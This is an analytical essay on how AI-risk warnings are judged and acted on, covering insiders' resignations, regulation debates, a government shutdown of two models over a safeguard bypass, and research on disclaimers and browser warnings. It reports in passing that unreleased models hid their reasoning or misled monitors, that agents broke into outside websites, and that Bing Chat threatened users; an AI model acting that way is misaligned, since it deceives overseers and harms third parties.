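Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought that the companies were courting investors before going public and using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who previously led the American testing institute CAISI, said that they were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose who would grade them, instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential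 risk drew attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thought that the talk drained political will that could have led to something useful.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

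Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the charge that it started warning to help its share sale. It doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors, because it could have wanted them for years. Its draft federal bill is evidence of both sincerity and self-interest. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents, which an insincere company would be unlikely to want, but it would also override some state laws.

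OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings come ahead of their IPOs, and that timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. Warnings make it harder to convince Wall Street, since an investor who believes a company's product may be banned or cause a disaster should pay less for its shares. Companies selling shares must also disclose serious risks, so some warnings would appear anyway.

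Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues that the typical chief executive of a large technology company plays down the risk. Burke reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarm. If warnings were simply good advertising, one would expect the whole industry to use them. These executives' stance counts against an industry-wide plot, but less against Rolfes's narrower charge that the largest AI developers use safety to keep out smaller ones. Rolfes thought Nvidia could also benefit, from deals to supply those largest developers with computing power.

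Shoker's charge is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, and its title states the result. The experiments concern the attention of ordinary people, however, and a parliamentary committee with limited time could still spend all of it on extinction risk.

The companies probably have mixed motives, but their warnings can still be true. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, responded to the alarm over Mythos by saying that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics", Hindustan Times reported. AISI then tested the model and found that it could complete the 32-step attack. A bank that had stopped looking into the warning after Sacks's comment would have missed that result.

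### What a warning costs the messenger

A *costly signal* is an act that would demand too great a sacrifice from the sender if the warning were insincere. However large the sacrifice, the act is evidence of sincerity only if someone who didn't believe the warning would be much less likely to do it.

OpenAI's pauses are moderate evidence of its sincerity. They lost it time against a competitor that kept going and had not promised to pause. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But by 1 September OpenAI had announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, so the delay lasted weeks. OpenAI's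 agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, so a company that cared only about lawsuits might have paused as well.

A company can give up much less than it seems to by keeping a model private. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as calling this part of its standard research process. Staff were also using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so Anthropic still got much of the benefit. For both reasons, the decision shouldn't count as a sacrifice. Restricting Mythos Preview in April was a better signal, because Anthropic turned away customers who wanted to pay for it.

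An employee who resigns over AI risks is likely to be sincere, because someone who privately thought the danger was invented would have little reason to give up the job. In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him accusing the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. He left one of the most sought-after employers in the world shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public.

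Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. Large companies employ people with very different views. If one employee in 1,000 would resign in alarm whether or not the danger were real, a company with 3,000 staff would have about three such resignations. Resignations are also not always independent. Kokotajlo told Burke that he had counselled Coxon beforehand. People can leave for more than one reason, too. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes departures from both companies in February, including that of a researcher who left partly to write poetry.

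Kokotajlo had taken a clearer financial risk in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although the company could have cancelled shares he had already earned. When he refused, he didn't know that OpenAI would later drop the condition.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns publicly. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those who gave their names risked their careers in a small industry. Anonymity reduced that risk but kept readers from checking what a signer knew. Still, the anonymity of all four current OpenAI employees supports the letter's complaint that staff feared retaliation.

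The largest group of insiders spoke anonymously. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that leaders would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

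The sources stayed in their jobs, so they would face consequences only if their employer identified them, and the law protects only some of them. The number of sources is more persuasive than what they sacrificed, but readers can't tell how independent their accounts are. Two dozen people who each saw a different test are much stronger evidence than two dozen who heard about the same one. The report may also have hurt their employers financially. In trading before the market opened that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time. One day's price is weak evidence, though, particularly because investors were also reacting to news about Nvidia.

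Former sceptics have a different kind of credibility, because they have rarely given warnings before. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who advised against releasing Mythos in March, had spent years debunking AI developers' claims. In 2019, while at Google, he thought OpenAI was "unreasonable" to suggest that its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release. In the table of invented rates, the lifelong sceptic misses 40% of dangers, but his warning is stronger evidence of danger than the evaluator's because he seldom warns without cause.

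Carlini's case is less clear-cut, because by March he worked for Anthropic, whose model he was describing. In June the company sent him to Washington to help argue that it should be allowed to release Fable 5. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier warning, since Fable 5 had safeguards that the March version lacked, but both the warning and the reassurance suited what Anthropic was doing at the time. He showed a room of security experts how the models he was using had found serious flaws in Linux and in the publishing software Ghost, where he had never found one himself. This was his best evidence, and it didn't depend on his reputation, because the people who maintain that software could check whether the flaws were real.

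## Why a believed warning may not lead to action

People can fully accept a warning and still not act on it, sometimes for good reasons. A Linux maintainer who has reproduced a flaw that Carlini reported no longer needs to trust Carlini, but still has to decide whether to fix it this week. That decision depends on how long the fix takes, what other work is waiting and who would be harmed if the flaw isn't fixed.

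### When acting is worth the cost

Meteorologists have long used a *cost-loss rule* to work out when a forecast justifies a precaution. Acting pays when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* × *e*),

where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss the harm would cause, *e* is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting.

Suppose an AI-driven attack on a hospital would do $50 million of damage, and new access controls costing $1 million would prevent 40% of it. The controls would save $20 million in an attack, so they are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5%.

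That threshold is right for the hospital only if it bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that the hospital would lose $10 million, its patients $35 million and its software supplier $5 million, and that the hospital alone pays for the controls.

| Whose costs and losses count | Cost | Loss | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's together | $1 million | $50 million | 5% |
| The hospital's | $1 million | $10 million | 25% |
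| The patients' | Nothing | $35 million | Any chance at all |
| The hospital's, if it must compensate patients | $1 million | $45 million | 5.6% |
| The hospital's, with a government grant of $800,000 | $200,000 | $10 million | 5% |

If everyone accepts that the chance of an attack is 10%, the patients should want the controls, but the hospital's finance director can correctly reply that they would lose the hospital money. A warning would change that answer only if it raised the hospital's estimate above 25%. A warning from a company that often warns needlessly might raise it to 14%, and one from a careful evaluator might raise it to 47%. But the controls are worth buying for everyone together even at 10%. A government could get the hospital to buy them without persuading it that the risk is higher, either by making it compensate patients or by paying most of their cost.

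A developer that believes a warning may still not delay a model, because it pays for the delay while most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. The developer's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. If a $5 billion company releases a model that does $100 billion of damage, they lose at most $5 billion. For them, a precaution is worth its cost only if the damage is at least 20 times as likely as it would need to be if they bore the full loss.

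The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, but a hospital that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million may sensibly pay more than $1 million to remove that risk. The rule also needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for most dangers from AI.

### Responsibility, capacity and competition

If several parties could prevent the same harm, each may wait for another to pay for preventing it. When an agent breaks into a website during a test, the developer, the company running the test and the website's owner could each have acted beforehand. The Trump administration has relied on the threat of lawsuits to determine who should bear the cost, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that act without instructions. Jay Clayton, the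 director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, gave a simpler answer in a television interview on 17 October. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His statement doesn't settle the law, and it doesn't address cases where a customer has given the agent far too much access.

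Other recipients know that the job is theirs but lack the people to do it. The open-source maintainers, for example, had repaired only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The American government's testing centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also short of people. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISSI's director lost the job within days of starting in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In November it had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute, and it had stopped publishing its findings, so users such as hospitals could not act on them.

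Former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials there might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped the attention would bring more money, and both could happen.

Competition can keep people from acting on a danger they take seriously. After Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted companies to make AI safer. But he opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Stronger evidence of danger would therefore change his position only if it outweighed what he thinks the United States would lose.

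A developer that believes a warning may still not pause, because a pause does much less good if rivals continue. David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He was right that nobody was preventing them, but an example with invented figures shows why a developer might not want to pause alone. If a catastrophe would cost it $20 billion, and pausing alone would cost it $1 billion in lost business and prevent 10% of the loss, pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. If all developers pause together, each loses perhaps $200 million and they prevent 60% of the loss, so pausing is worthwhile for each of them if the chance is above about 1.7%. This difference shows why Sam Altman, who agreed with Amodei, asked the government for help with international coordination.

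Recipients also lose time if they have to work out a response during an emergency. The voluntary federal practices of 16 October for developers include building ways to stop an agent quickly, rehearsing their use, and agreeing on how to rate an incident's severity. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also recommends that leaders approve a risk assessment before a training run starts or resumes. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves how to treat the June alert about its agents. A rule written in advance, such as stopping any agent that reaches an outside server, would have left less to their judgment, but it would also have stopped some harmless tests.

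Legislators face the same problem on a larger scale. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter regulation, argues that people should draft good laws now for use after the next shocking incident. He expects many of the politicians who get involved then to know little about AI, and some to want to punish the companies. A ready draft would help make up for their lack of knowledge, but an angry legislature might well ignore it.

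### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm wastes the effort of acting on it and may make people slower to respond to the next one. Much of the evidence on this *warning fatigue* comes from tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. After controlling for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But they didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings, and the areas may have differed in ways their controls missed.

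Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done after a warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false didn't match their county's record, so it isn't clear how the false alarms could have discouraged them.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter. However, people may overstate how careful they are in surveys, a problem that doesn't affect Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures.

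In a laboratory game by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), players decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Together, these studies suggest that a very poor record can do harm, but they give little reason to withhold a well-founded warning just because it might prove false.

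AI warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and people can find out whether a tornado came. If a developer restricts a model it considers dangerous and nothing happens, outsiders can't easily tell whether the restriction worked or the danger was never real, so they may count a success as a false alarm.

False warnings can also use up a recipient's time without changing how much they trust the sender. Stenberg had to work through 19 mistaken reports about curl. Even if he believed the next report as readily as the first, he had less time for it.

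### GPT-2 and later warnings

People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating often mention GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

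That result alone doesn't prove the warning was wrong, since the delay might have prevented some misuse. But two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and released a copy of GPT-2 in August, and no obvious disaster followed. GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Cheap machine-written spam became common a few years later, with more capable models, so OpenAI was arguably early about the danger rather than mistaken.

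Nobody seems to have measured whether the GPT-2 episode made later warnings less effective. Carlini dismissed the GPT-2 warning but later gave a similar one about Mythos. This suggests that a sceptical expert can set aside an old false alarm when he can examine new evidence, though most people who receive a warning can't examine the evidence. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, but that doesn't show that Sacks had GPT-2 in mind when he dismissed the Mythos warning.

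A rough calculation suggests how much one false alarm should weaken later warnings. Suppose a bank thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, issuing warnings for 10% of its safe models, or careless, issuing them for 60%. Either kind would issue warnings for 90% of its dangerous models. After one false alarm, the bank should put the chance that the developer is careless at 86%. If the bank starts with a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, a warning now raises this to 16%, whereas it would have raised it to 22% before the false alarm. A bank that acts when the chance of danger exceeds 20% would therefore have acted on the warning before the false alarm but not after it, while a bank that acts above 5% would act in both cases.

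### How much evidence should regulation require?

A legislature that believes a warning may still want more proof before it passes a law. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if policymakers want "highly committal" measures, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They also called for research on *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information that is already in library books, a law restricting chatbots protects very few people.

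Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can hide a danger that hasn't caused harm yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

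Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They criticised Bommasani's article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. Bommasani and his co-authors also supported incident reporting and testing, although they gave regulators no specific role in either.

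The two sides disagree more about cheaper rules than about a ban. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. They favour process rules that produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals for these rules. Under the cost-loss rule, such measures need less proof of risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. A reporting law that costs $20 million and prevents 5% of the loss is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 4%. A halt to development that costs $4 billion and prevents half the loss is worth its cost only if that chance is above 80%.

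California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seems to have applied something like this distinction. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

Sceptics can object that the probabilities in such calculations are guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the risk from future human-level AI isn't meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate it. This is a serious objection to precise figures, but waiting isn't neutral either, since a legislature that waits is betting that the danger is small or slow to arrive. Process rules also have drawbacks, including paperwork that may outlast its usefulness.

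Events in 2026 mostly support Casper and colleagues' argument about reporting. CNA noted that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Legislators who wanted evidence before requiring reports therefore depended on the companies to disclose it, or on someone else happening to find it.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

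The American government's fastest response to an AI warning in 2026 relied on a disputed Amazon report about ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

On Friday 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

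Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the bypass technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models could find them without any bypass. This was an argument about marginal risk, since switching off Fable 5 prevents only a small share of the loss if attackers can use another model. Anthropic added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the American government and AISI.

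More than 100 security specialists also asked the government to lift the order. According to The Siasat Daily, they warned that taking away the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. Some worked for companies with an interest in AI, such as Nvidia, but their objection is easy to check against events, since the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos as well.

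Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. On that Friday afternoon they couldn't know how far the bypass went, and they could reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. Hindustan Times reported that some were also frustrated that they couldn't immediately reach Amodei, although someone close to the company said he was on the phone within an hour. These reasons better justify a pause of a few days, while experts examine the technique, than one of 18 days. They also don't explain why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The government probably chose export controls because it could apply them within hours.

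On 26 June, the government let more than 100 trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that access would return from the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) describes one of these steps, a new classifier that filters out attempts to exploit software flaws. Amazon's warning therefore led to a concrete safeguard, but Anthropic might have added the classifier without the shutdown if officials had sent it Amazon's findings and asked for a fix.

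### From "hoax" to a reporting demand

Three months later, on 14 September, Trump publicly dismissed a much broader warning. Two days after Amodei's essay, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026). By 9 October, his task force was telling developers that reporting incidents was "not optional".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
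|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger to humanity a hoax |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force |
| 9 October | The task force demands incident reports |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 12 November | The task force urges agencies to limit liability |

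The change was smaller than these words suggest. In September Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), treats the accord as a move towards lighter regulation than the voluntary testing scheme Trump ordered in June. The task force's job under its charter was to recommend improvements using existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The October demand required Trump to accept only that AI companies should tell the government when their models misuse its systems, not that AI could destroy humanity.

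Incidents best explain the timing of the demand. The task force said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why Trump had created the force, in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). But Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the far more serious attack on Hugging Face. One difference may be that the visa applications involved a federal department, so the government was now an affected party with its own reason to want prompt reports.

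Incidents can't be the whole explanation, because Trump created the task force five days before the demand. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that public concern about catastrophic risks had grown too great for the administration to ignore. Polls only partly support this. Most Americans were already worried in the spring, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives barely changed between March and September. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% opposed data centres in their communities, but people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices. Existing worries may have become more important to voters as the incidents accumulated, but these polls didn't measure that.

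The elections gave politicians a deadline for responding to those worries. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) described AI as a political liability for Trump before the midterms. Nine days after the vote, his task force was offering companies relief instead of threatening them, which is consistent with the October demand having been partly for voters. The official reason for the relief, to encourage reporting, is also plausible, and the new Congress had increased the pressure on the administration to act on AI. Wiblin estimated that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Democrats' large victory.

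The most likely explanation is that incidents determined when the government acted and what it asked for, while the coming election made doing nothing politically riskier. Researchers could test this with records of the White House's internal discussions, but not with the public timeline, because the incidents, the worry and the campaign all peaked within a few weeks.

### Promises made before the emergency

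A company can promise how it will respond to a dangerous finding before it knows what it will have to give up to keep that promise. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the change, which Semafor and Transformer both covered, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

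Anthropic's new position is consistent with the calculation that a company pausing alone would lose a lot and prevent little if its rivals continued. It is also more honest to withdraw a promise than to leave it in place and break it under pressure. But competition was the pressure that a binding promise needed to withstand. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would.

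In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee what they would do if the intelligence services or AISI warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would treat such a warning as a top priority. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could stop training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, speaking for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

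Both men acknowledged that their companies can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. Anthropic's assurance also depends on whether it finds the evidence convincing. In June it disabled Fable 5 because the American government ordered it to, while disputing that the evidence justified the order. With only a voluntary assurance, it could have left the model running. A stronger promise would specify what evidence is enough, who decides and how soon the model must go offline. The companies that host the model would have to agree to the same terms. Otherwise AISI could spend the first days of an emergency arguing with a developer about whether AISI's test results are convincing.

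## Warnings shown to users of AI products

A developer that keeps selling a model despite a known weakness can still warn its users. The product can show the warning during use, so it doesn't have to reach them through a ministry or a newspaper. But users open the product to get something done, and reading a warning delays them.

AI products use four main kinds of warning.

| Kind | Example | What the user must do | Where it commonly fails |
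|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disclaimer | A line under the chat box about possible mistakes | Notice a line that never changes, work out which answers it matters for, and check them | People stop seeing it |
| Triggered warning | A crisis line's number after a message about suicide | Accept that it applies to them, and call | The system misses the message, or reacts to harmless ones |
| Expression of uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but…" at the start of an answer | Understand that this answer needs checking, and check it | The doubt doesn't match the actual errors |
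| Confirmation step | A request for approval before an agent sends money | Judge the action, and refuse it if it is wrong | People approve without reading |

The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to a cake recipe and a drug dose, so it leaves users with the difficult task of deciding which answers to check. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog questions whether this warning is enough to protect people who come to see a chatbot as a person.

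A triggered warning is more specific, but it depends on software detecting the danger. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of these but also reacts to 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would show a crisis line's number in 90 where it is needed and 999 where it isn't. This error rate is probably acceptable for a phone number, which takes a second to ignore. It would be much harder to defend if the detector locked people out of their accounts.

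### Uncertainty inside an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges make people less likely to accept wrong answers. In September 2023 they gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers chose the questions so that half the AI's answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

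| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Even first-person hedges only brought people's accuracy back to about that of the group without AI, which also worked faster.

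These results depend on the AI being wrong half the time. If a product is right 95% of the time and hedges every answer, it casts doubt on 19 correct answers for each wrong one. Its users would soon learn to ignore the hedges, or would waste time checking.

Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, so people could not use a hedge to tell whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made them more careful in general. Hedges that matched the AI's errors might help more, but earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that the confidence and doubt models expressed matched their accuracy poorly.

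Whether people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words used to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge, probably in part because a fluent explanation with links followed the hedge.

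Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so hedges would help less and more of the checking they prompt would be unnecessary. The experiment by Kim and colleagues also shows why a company might avoid hedges. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges.

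### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models add a medical disclaimer to their answers. Between February and April 2025, they asked each model 500 common health questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

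The baseline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them to 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 2.1%.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%.

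The researchers did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so models may still have sent people to the doctor as disclaimers declined. They also queried the models through an API, so they would have missed a disclaimer displayed permanently on a company's website. Companies have since replaced the latest models in the count several times, so it can't show how models behave in late 2026.

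The study also did not test whether the missing disclaimers would have changed what any patient did. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read images more accurately added fewer disclaimers, and they saw this as a possible danger because even an accurate model can't replace a doctor. Newer models could be both better at reading images and less inclined to add disclaimers, without one causing the other. The researchers recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. These aims conflict, because someone who sees a disclaimer on 50 answers about colds may not read the stronger one on the answer about chest pain.

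### How people respond to browser warnings

Web browsers provide the best measurements of how people respond to software warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings recorded in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and early summer of 2013. Each warning filled the page but allowed the user to continue. Some concerned malicious software or phishing, in which a fake website tries to steal passwords. Others concerned certificates, which browsers use to check that they have a secure connection to the right website.

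| Share of warnings that users heeded, 2013 | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| Certificate problem | 67.0% | 29.8% |

Participants in laboratory studies often ignored browser security warnings, which is partly why many security specialists had thought that people ignore all of them. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue past the warning. The browser data came from people's normal browsing, although only from users who agreed to share it.

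Chrome's certificate warning did much worse than the others. One reason may be *habituation*, in which people respond less to something they have met many times without consequence. Faulty website settings often cause certificate warnings when there is no attack, so people learn that continuing is usually harmless. Chrome users dismissed warnings about the most common certificate problem fastest and most often, continuing 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the rarer problem of expired certificates.

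Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. This may have made Firefox users less habituated to warnings, but it also affects the measured share of warnings that users ignore. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second faulty site nine times. She would ignore 50% of her warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she behaved the same way in both.

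Requiring more clicks to get past a warning had little effect. Chrome required two clicks for its malware and phishing warnings and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users ignored the warnings more often. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as necessary. Links to further explanation had even less effect, since users opened Chrome's in only 1.6% of cases.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned the certificate warning. The new version replaced technical terms with plain words, made the button that leads back to safety bright blue, and moved the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". In a randomized comparison among users of Chrome's test releases, people heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time, the new wording in the old design 32.1% of the time, and the new wording in the new design 58.3% of the time. After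 Google released the new version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The new design protected people but taught them little about the threat. In a separate survey, 49% of those who read the new text correctly answered that the danger was somebody reading their email rather than malicious software, compared with 38% for the old text. Guessing between the two answers would have produced about 50%. Some people may also have turned back because they couldn't find the link to continue. Felt and colleagues found no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre, but they couldn't count people who switched browsers.

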